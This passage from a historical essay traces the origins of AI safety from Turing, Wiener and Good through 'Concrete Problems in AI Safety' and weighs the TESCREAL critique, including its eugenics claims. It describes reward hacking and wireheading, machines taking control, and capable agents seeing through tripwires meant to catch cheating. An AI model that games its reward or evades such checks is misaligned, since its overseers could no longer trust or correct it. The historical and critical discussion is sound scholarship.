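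Butler's letter was satire, and he had no idea how a machine might think. But the serious part of his argument lasted, which was that people keep improving machines because it suits them and depend on them a little more each time. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that he reworked the letter into a chapter of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, cited that novel in a talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He argued that machines which could learn would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he said, people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing did not claim to have proved any of this. A year earlier he had admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive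 nature" for his views on machine thought, as Burden et al. recall, and had defended conjectures as a guide to research.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closest to the modern alignment problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener disputed the comforting idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

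Wiener thought that militaries might well use the same technique to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He also gave an everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realised he should have stopped it. Faster machines made the problem worse, because they might finish their task long before anyone understood what they were doing. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

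Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation later that year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from what people have given it. Samuel was right that the program did only what its instructions and past games led it to do, but he could not foresee its moves, and Wiener's argument depends only on that unpredictability.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design another, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",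 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good mentioned the danger only in that last clause, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believed in 1999.

All four men wrote before the transhumanist movement existed, so the fear of losing control to machines cannot have started there, but later researchers often encountered it there. Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good for his 1993 essay on the Singularity, and the Extropians took the idea largely from Vinge. Wiener's influence is harder to trace. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes him at length and expresses surprise at how much he overlaps with Yudkowsky's writing on friendly AI. That surprise suggests the forum had reached these ideas without much help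 from Wiener, though one post is weak evidence. Stuart Russell, however, quoted Wiener's sentence about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019), so at least one leading figure in alignment cited a source that predates transhumanism.

### Safety engineering

Safety engineers try to reduce the harm that engineered systems do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) divides this work into identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to lower the total risk. This work doesn't require a view about superintelligence or the far future.

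Much of the theory came from studying disasters. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why safe organisations become dangerous. Managers push to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and each small saving seems harmless until the organisation has drifted past the limit of safe operation.

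Software brought a new difficulty, because it can cause an accident without anything breaking. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the machine could fire a powerful beam without the equipment that normally spread it out. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found the same programming mistake in an older model, where it had hurt nobody because a physical lock stopped the beam. The manufacturer had removed these locks from the new machine and relied on the software. The central idea of system safety is Leveson's conclusion that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and the company, and that engineers cannot establish it by checking one part at a time.

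Other industries had already built such thinking into their rules. The aviation software standard DO-178B, published in 1992, graded each program from A to E by the harm its failure could cause, and required the most evidence for level A programs, whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

System safety supports the case for several origins less than it seems to, because most of this tradition reached AI safety late. Bo and colleagues count Perrow and Rasmussen among the ancestors of AI safety and AI ethics. But the work they cite for system safety within AI safety dates from 2022 and 2023, and they describe it as part of the response to critics who thought the field too narrow. Roman Yampolskiy was an exception who was already proposing "AI safety engineering" in 2011.

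*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), written by a team largely from Google DeepMind, concludes that parts of software safety engineering carry over to AI but are not enough by themselves. An aviation engineer can check a program against a written list of what it must do, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and often nobody can write down in advance the right behaviour for every case.

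### Computer scientists before 2016

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published a conference paper, "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)". The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni were building "softbots", programs that carried out tasks on a computer network, and they worried that these programs would follow instructions too literally. A softbot told to free up disk space might delete a user's irreplaceable files.

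They proposed two kinds of instruction to prevent this. "Dont-disturb" named conditions the agent must never violate while carrying out a plan. "Restore" named things it could change temporarily but had to put back, so an agent that unpacked a compressed file to read it would compress it again afterwards. They admitted that defining harm in general was much harder, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Nothing in the paper concerns human extinction, but the softbot does what its user asked and ruins something the user forgot to mention, which is the same basic fault as that of Bostrom's paperclip machine on a far smaller scale.

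Researchers in formal verification sought a stronger guarantee than ordinary testing, which checks only the cases somebody thought to try. They describe a system and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that the system can never enter a forbidden state. By 2015 they had applied this method to the software that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces today's work on robots that operate around people partly to control theory and to the safety culture of aerospace, where engineers combine such proofs with backup hardware. However, a proof applies to the real system only if the mathematical description is accurate, and nobody had a comparable description of what a large neural network does.

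A large part of what people now call AI safety is work on robustness, which means reliable performance on unusual or hostile inputs. This work came from researchers who wanted to understand neural networks or to stop attackers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda in this way, and the network identified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. Computer security researchers had been studying a related problem for years, because spammers reword their messages to get past filters that learn.

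### A test case: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, is the best example of how these traditions mixed. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

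| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes, because it earns its reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's phone, because nobody can check every item it picks up |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see whether that works |
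| Distributional shift | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory |

**Negative side effects** had precedents in both traditions. Amodei and colleagues credited an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who had asked for help with the mathematics in 2012. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" was eighteen years older, but Amodei and colleagues mentioned that paper only near the end, in a list of earlier calls for work on safety. They also explained that if designers penalise the robot for every difference between the office now and the office at the start, it will try to stop everyone else from changing anything too. Another option was to limit the robot's influence using "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. But empowerment doesn't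 measure the size of an agent's effects, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit because it has two settings.

Research on **reward hacking** also came from both inside and outside the TESCREAL movement. The theory was mostly about "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Several papers on it appeared at a conference series on artificial general intelligence that Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, had helped to found. One contributor was Daniel Dewey, who later became Open Philanthropy's officer for AI risk. The real cases came from elsewhere. Engineers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. In online advertising, a system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, so clicks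 no longer reveal which adverts are useful. Economists knew the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

**Scalable oversight** owes its framing mainly to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper. The paper drew heavily on his informal essay about how to train an agent that sees its reward only part of the time. For example, a robot might learn that when a careful inspector is satisfied, the floor has no visible dirt, and then use visible dirt as an easily checked guide between inspections. Christiano was writing about how to control very capable AI, so this precedent belongs at least partly to the existential risk community, but the tools came from outside it. Robotics researchers had published a way to learn a reward from human feedback in 2014, and Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in 1993 that a high-level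 agent could set tasks for lower-level ones.

**Safe exploration** came almost entirely from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five problems, and referred readers to a long survey by Javier García and Fernando Fernández published the year before. Much of this work concerned machines that one bad experiment could wreck, such as robot helicopters. A designer can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules are enough only if the designer has anticipated every danger. Researchers had therefore tried judging a policy by its worst results as well as its average, and keeping the machine in states from which it could recover.

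Work on **distributional shift** came mostly from statistics. A system trained on one mix of cases may be confident but badly wrong when it is used on another. If the right answer for any given case stays the same and only the mix changes, statisticians can correct for this by weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀(*x*) is how common that kind of case was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use. Suppose that 10% of a robot's training photographs show the office at night, but it does half its work at night. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each daytime one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If only one photograph in a thousand showed the office at night, each night photograph would need a weight of 500, and the result would depend on a handful of pictures. Hidetoshi Shimodaira had published on this method in 2000. Yudkowsky's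 2008 chapter on AI includes a version of the problem in a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Amodei and colleagues cited the chapter only for its long-term concerns.

Existential risk writing contributed substantially to three of the five problems and very little to the other two. Amodei and colleagues remarked that side effects and reward hacking, and to a lesser extent oversight, had less earlier research behind them than the two problems of learning. The existential risk community had therefore contributed most to the problems that ordinary machine learning researchers had studied least. This supports the critics, because it suggests that people had to be worried about very powerful agents to find these problems interesting in 2012. Weld and Etzioni are the obvious exception.

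"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists no existential risk institute among its authors' affiliations. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. But the acknowledgements show how close the machine learning and existential risk communities had become. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme had supported Christiano, and the people thanked include Toby Ord, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky as well as Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean.

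"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that nobody needs to invoke a superintelligence with the wrong goal to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It lists the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", as groups that had not focused much on modern machine learning. But it does not dismiss the larger danger, which it describes as harder to gauge than small accidents, and it expresses the hope that the research will help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. It also discusses tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating agent, and warns that an agent sufficiently capable, more so than the paper's example of a cleaning robot, might see through them.

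David Krueger later described the paper as part of an effort to make concern about extinction respectable. His account deserves some weight because the authors thanked him for detailed feedback. It is compatible with their own account, since they could have wanted to make the long-term problem respectable and still have believed that practical experiments were the best way to work on it.

### Which "AI safety"?

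"Concrete Problems" has since been used to support both broad and narrow definitions of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its description of accidents as an example of what they call the Safety Conception, which is AI safety in the broad sense. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, says the field "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence and treats "Concrete Problems" as its landmark paper. This definition is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second one, the Catastrophic Conception, which resembles the narrow sense and limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems.

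Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers say AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but in practice treat it as the study of long-term or extreme risks. Such a researcher may well consider a study of biased hiring software to be outside the field. As evidence, they cite mission statements, an introductory series of posts on the alignment problem and influential papers that define the field by its concern with long-term or extreme risks.

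The critics' first claim, that AI safety began as a branch of existential risk studies, fails on the Safety Conception because that conception counts research on algorithmic bias as AI safety. Dean and colleagues trace that research to data mining and to older worries about bias in computer systems. They write that AI safety, fair machine learning and the study of robots working with people "lack a common origin". The claim is much more plausible on the Catastrophic Conception. Dean and colleagues use "AI safety" in a fairly narrow sense, and they say that the field took shape around fears that AI could endanger humanity, including long-standing worries about a technological singularity. They add that the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure was another motive.

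Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider an Engineering Conception, under which work counts as AI safety if it uses the methods of safety engineering. This would make Perrow a forerunner of the field but exclude Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which relies on philosophical argument. A definition that leaves out *Superintelligence* is hard to accept as a description of the field's history.

The review "AI Safety for Everyone" takes a broad view of AI safety, and so do Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who prefer the Safety Conception. They think it best explains what the field's projects have in common, and that it would reduce harm by giving researchers on bias and privacy a voice when governments ask for advice on safety. These may be good reasons to use the word "safety" broadly from now on, but they aren't evidence of who founded the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini even say that the Catastrophic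 Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which helps the critics, although their only support for this is a statement by MIRI.

In a May 2026 email to Religion News Service, Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it, saying that they attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answered that the idea is still fairly new, that people are using it more and more, and that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". In the reported remarks, Lazar did not name the missing strands, and Torres did not explain why the account could omit them. Lazar could have supported his objection with examples such as Wiener, Weld and Etzioni, and the researchers who studied safe exploration.

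### What the older work did not create

Gebru and Torres could accept all of these precedents and still argue that the older writers anticipated AI safety without founding it, because warnings and methods alone don't make a field. Turing, Wiener and Good set up no institute to study the danger and hired nobody to work on it. Weld and Etzioni issued a call to arms in 1994, but 22 years later Amodei and colleagues were still trying to explain why such problems had "received so little study". Burden et al. call most of the thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative. They date the online communities, the research centres and a more standard vocabulary to the following decade, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the leading figures.

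The comparison is unfair to the engineers and computer scientists. Research on aircraft software, computer security and safe reinforcement learning had staff, funding and journals long before 2016. It lacked only the name "AI safety", and the critics' answer depends heavily on that name. Adversarial examples would almost certainly have led to a large literature on robustness even if Bostrom had never written about extinction, because companies wanted to use neural networks in cars and hospitals.

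The case for existential risk as an origin is much stronger for work on supervising systems that people cannot easily check. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. The method continued the work on scalable oversight, and OpenAI later used a version of it to help turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Roboticists had already been learning rewards from human feedback, so someone else might eventually have developed the method for language models, but several of the people who did were worried about losing control of much more powerful machines.

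## Whether TESCREAL names one movement with roots in eugenics

The critics' third claim is that the seven ideologies make up a single movement today and that this movement comes from eugenics. If the ideologies are not one movement, then what a British biologist wrote in 1957 has little bearing on an engineer who tests language models today, even if it shaped the first transhumanists.

### The case for one bundle

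Gebru and Torres used the acronym partly for convenience. Whenever they mentioned Bostrom, they had to explain his links to all seven ideologies, from his part in the Extropian movement to his help in founding longtermism, and they needed similar lists for other people. Torres said this had made the paper "unmanageable" at a 2023 event whose transcript Truthdig published.

The finished paper gives more substantial reasons, starting with the ideologies' shared ancestry. In Torres's account, transhumanism is the backbone, and extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism ("transhumanism on steroids") are versions of it. Torres says rationalism arose because people who want to build a transhumanist future need to think clearly. Effective altruism roughly resulted from rationalists turning to morality, and longtermism developed when effective altruists learned from cosmology how many people could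 live in the future.

This works well for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which are hard to tell apart. It works less well for the others, as Gebru noticed at the same event when she said that the "REAL" part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) "does not have to be transhumanist". She still saw a utilitarian habit of maximising something in all seven. But utilitarianism dates from the eighteenth century, long before eugenics, so if that habit is what connects effective altruism to the rest, the connection doesn't mean that effective altruism has roots in eugenics.

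The overlap in membership is better evidence. Gebru said they chose one acronym because the members "all go to the same conferences" and belong to each other's movements. Bostrom's institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, effective altruism's main organisation. Well before 2023, an acquaintance told Gebru that Peter Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and urged the audience to work on AI. Leaders and donors did move between these groups. But Gebru and Torres drew their examples from the most prominent people, who tend to know each other in any field, so we can't tell from these examples how many ordinary members did the same.

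The groups also share a picture of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. Torres describes the good outcome as people telling a machine to cure ageing, and the machine thinking for about a minute and doing it. In the bad outcome, the machine kills everyone. Gebru calls these "two sides of the same coin", because the same people predict both and think they should be the ones to steer between them. Torres told Religion News Service that the Singularity resembles the Rapture and that freezing the dead offers a kind of resurrection. The comparison is suggestive but fits many movements. In Asterisk, Ozy Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

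Finally, the paper cites the ideologies' influence. Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Andreessen and three others among the people who subscribe to the ideologies or to their vision of the future, and reports that together they have contributed tens of billions of dollars. That much money makes the subject important, but it isn't evidence that the recipients agree. Moskovitz has paid for a large share of AI safety research, while Andreessen thinks people who want to delay AI are responsible for deaths.

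Gebru and Torres write that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, but they also write that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Many people who repeat their claim leave out this qualification.

### What the objectors say

Brennan, a rationalist writer, partly accepts this in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle." Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would have to start with what the parties share, such as choosing leaders by voting, and would call it liberal democracy. The term "TESCREAL" can help outsiders in the same way.

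Brennan complains that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. The peasant's lesson, for example, doesn't imply that Democrats and Republicans want the same taxes. The limit that Gebru and Torres put on their claim answers only part of this complaint, because it covers people who work on AGI without subscribing to the ideologies but not effective altruists who have no interest in transhumanism. Torres also describes TESCREALism as a single secular religion, which suggests that its members share beliefs and not only background assumptions.

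Brennan also says that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. In one of Torres's favourite examples, Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse to torture one person for fifty years or to give an unimaginable number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Anyone who thinks that small harms add up, and that the torture is as bad as 10³⁰ specks, must choose the torture, because Yudkowsky's number was far larger than 10³⁰. Torres sees choosing the torture as a sign of a robotic way of thinking. Brennan replies that moral philosophers often argue about repugnant cases to find out where their principles fail, and that nobody will ever face a choice involving that many people.

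Torres worries about the way of thinking behind longtermism, and told the 2023 event that they left it partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Many of these movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the ends justify the means. If the end is paradise, Torres asked, "what means are off the table?" Torres also cites Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind", as Globaia records.

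Brennan answers that most people in these movements deliberately stop before the extreme conclusion, which they call "getting off the crazy train", though they find it hard to justify where they stop. According to Brennan, 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs, and effective altruists universally condemned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, for his fraud. Bankman-Fried is still an awkward case for this defence, because he set out to earn as much as possible in order to give it away. His case shows that condemning a fraud afterwards is a weak safeguard, though one fraud isn't enough to conclude that the reasoning usually leads to crime.

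Eli Sennesh and James Hughes object to the label from the political left. Hughes, a sociologist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a transhumanist. In a June 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they wrote that critics had tied separate philosophies into a "toxic, reactionary bundle" and blamed it on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They argued that some of these philosophies contradict each other, called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments", and asked for a left-wing futurism that would correct the philosophies' faults. In 2025 they discussed their objections to the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

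The TESCREAL thesis isn't a conspiracy theory, because a conspiracy theory needs a secret, and Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, public mailing lists and declared donations. The objection that the seven philosophies are incompatible is more serious. Torres answers it when explaining the acronym, by pointing out that the same people keep turning up under several of the labels. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could each accept most of the seven, so the philosophies can't all exclude one another. The objectors have a better argument in Hughes's own career, since he has spent years promoting transhumanism alongside public welfare and regulation.

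Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the objection more lightly on a podcast in December 2024: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." Cosmism is the weakest part of the acronym. Brennan calls it a near-synonym for extropianism, and Gebru said at the 2023 event that she hadn't known what it was until she read Goertzel for the paper. Torres responds that people can hold cosmist hopes without using the name, and points to Sam Altman, who expects humans to merge with machines and has written that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". At least one cosmist was also close to Habryka's community in its early days. Goertzel was for a time director of research at the Singularity Institute, from which LessWrong came.

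### Libertarians, regulators and the global poor

If TESCREAL is one movement, knowing that somebody belongs to it ought to tell an outsider something about what that person wants.

Critics can infer very little about a person's views on the role of government from the label "TESCREAL". In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes the Extropians as very libertarian, with Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list, and determined to build advanced technologies as fast as they could. Yudkowsky agreed with them in 2000, when he planned to fight or evade any regulation of AI. He now supports an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it, even those with nuclear weapons. Critics can fairly say that the same people are still involved even when their politics have changed, but then "TESCREAL" identifies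 a social network rather than a shared political position.

Effective altruism is a harder case for the critics because it began with a concern for global poverty. Its founders took much of their inspiration from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them should also give money to save children far away. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promised a tenth of their income to the most effective charities against poverty. None of this required a view about posthumans. Torres's description of the movement as rationalists turning to morality leaves out most of this history.

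Longtermism came later. Torres explains the change by comparing the 1.3 billion people living in severe poverty with an estimated 10⁵⁸ people who could live in the future. If a donor could raise the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives, hundreds of millions of times the number of people in severe poverty. Brennan replies that nobody gives money on such odds. People who work on AI risk generally think that dangerous AI is likely within decades, and someone who believed that would want to prevent it for the sake of people already alive. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy also split their money between present and future people instead of putting it all where the expected gain is largest.

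The critics have two good pieces of evidence on effective altruism. First, Ord began working with Bostrom before the movement existed, and in 2006 they published a defence of enhancing human intelligence together. Second, the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a way of scoring people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, revealed that candidates earned points only for an IQ above 120 and lost them for a normal IQ of 100. Globaia adds that people working on poverty or climate change scored low and those working on AI scored highest. A centre that tried this had plainly moved a long way from malaria nets, although it only tested the scheme and did not speak for every donor.

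### Halting AI or hastening it

These people disagree most publicly about whether to build superintelligence now. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky want to stop, while "accelerationists" want to go as fast as possible. Some accelerationists use the name effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began partly as a parody of effective altruism. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned violence and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

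Torres told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the dispute between effective altruists and accelerationists is vicious but "among family members who share most everything else". Torres argues that they differ over timing. Effective altruists mostly think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is, but both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies. According to an early e/acc website, its founders had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". DAIR quotes Torres's earlier verdict that the two visions of the future are "more or less identical".

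Torres makes the fullest case for this in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. A footnote in a 2024 report from MIRI, their institute, says that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday would be tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Torres thinks the book's title omits the words "in the near future".

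Torres then accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "extinction" in an unusual sense. If *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors, philosophers call it final extinction. If our species dies out after creating posthumans, that is terminal extinction but not final extinction. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. As evidence, Torres quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism won't be better. In another conversation, Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun.

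These quotations are evidence that Yudkowsky values posthumans at least as highly as humans, but Torres gives less weight to their context. Yudkowsky added that this was not the choice humanity faces, and in another passage he saw the case for letting living people keep their ordinary brains if they wanted to. Torres also quotes a rambling remark about clearing the humans off the Earth to leave it as a park, and interprets it as a plan to eliminate people. It can be read at least as naturally as a description of people who have moved into computers and preserved the planet for sentimental reasons.

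Much of this depends on an old philosophical puzzle. Suppose that in some distant future everyone chooses to have their mind copied onto a computer, and their bodies die. Everyone has then died unless a copy with all of a person's memories and preferences is that person, which philosophers haven't settled. Brennan, who calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", accepts that Torres may believe the copy isn't the person, but resents Torres's contempt for people who believe it is. "Pro-extinctionist" is therefore accurate only if the copy isn't the person, and even then it hardly describes what Yudkowsky thinks he wants.

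The family argument is also weaker for Andreessen than for the founders of e/acc. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and fabulously rich. Andreessen once called himself a TESCREAList, but he may not have meant it seriously, since the same profile also calls him an "embracer of variance." Brennan grants that the two sides have a lot in common and thinks this is why they dislike each other so much.

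Whether the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the accelerationists is minor depends on what one is trying to predict. Torres groups people by the civilisation they would like to see in a million years, which puts Yudkowsky with the accelerationists. But Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban on building one. If governments banned it tomorrow, Torres and Yudkowsky would both welcome the ban and the accelerationists would oppose it. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree later if someone found a way to control superintelligence, which Torres thinks is impossible.

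The movement to halt AI has also drawn people from outside the bundle. Gebru said in 2023 that Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" and that the older neural network researchers generally hadn't been either. She thinks he changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Even if Tegmark did persuade him to share his fears, it doesn't follow that Bengio also adopted Tegmark's hopes for the cosmos.

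### From Julian Huxley to the Extropians

Eugenics can be part of a movement's history, its members' beliefs, or what they want parents and governments to do now. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others, but the critics often switch between them without saying so.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, and its supporters tried to change who had children. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics kept others from having any. These methods would have taken many generations to work. The second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s, which raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Torres counts modern transhumanism as part of the second wave, but says that first-wave eugenicists invented transhumanism.

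The inventor they mean is Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director of UNESCO. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself". Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says he developed the idea during his presidency, but the essay came out two years before it began. By then he had been active in the society for decades, and he continued to support eugenics afterwards. In 1962 he told a symposium that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that the wrong people were having the most children, and he said the trend had to be reversed.

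The historical link is real, and transhumanists have embraced it. Bostrom quoted Huxley's passage in his own 2005 history of the movement. But a large part of the scientific establishment in Huxley's generation supported eugenics in some form. Hermann Muller, the geneticist who warned about fallout and signed the Russell-Einstein manifesto, wanted women to conceive with sperm from outstanding men and defended the idea at the same symposium in 1962. By the standard that makes transhumanism eugenic in origin, the scientists' campaign against nuclear weapons would be too, because Muller was one of its founders.

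About thirty years separate Huxley's essay from Max More's group, and no organisation connects them. The Extropians adopted the ambition to transcend human nature, but they were libertarians who objected to governments running schools, let alone breeding programmes. Critics object to what some members believed. Globaia reports that the paper cites messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropian list ranked races by intelligence. Other members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." They may have thought the accusation unfair, or they may have seen the resemblance themselves. Either way, there was racism on the list, and some members wanted nothing to do with the label.

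### Bostrom's list and Bostrom's email

Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, with the word in quotation marks, among the crunches in his 2002 list of existential risks. He wrote that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. If this continued for long enough, humanity might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. He then argued that this was not a reason to worry, because IQ scores had been rising for a century, parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children, and evolution works too slowly to matter before other developments overtook it.

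Huxley had expressed the same fear in the same vocabulary forty years earlier, so the intellectual inheritance is clear. But Huxley thought the trend was urgent, while Bostrom mentioned it in order to dismiss it. Critics who say that Bostrom listed it "alongside nuclear war" are right about the list but leave out his conclusion. His remedy is more revealing, because he assumed that parents would use genetic engineering to have smarter children and showed no sign of objecting.

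In 1996, Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, sent an email to the Extropian mailing list during an argument about how bluntly people should speak. He wrote in crude terms that black people were less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear it as hatred, and used a racial slur to show what he meant.

In January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology, because he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He said he completely repudiated it and that it didn't represent his views, then or now. He did not say that the claim about intelligence was false. He wrote that unequal access to education and health care causes gaps in ability, and left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes play any part. He also said he did not support eugenics in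 the usual sense of the word, but thought parents using IVF should be able to screen their embryos. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email as reprehensible. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

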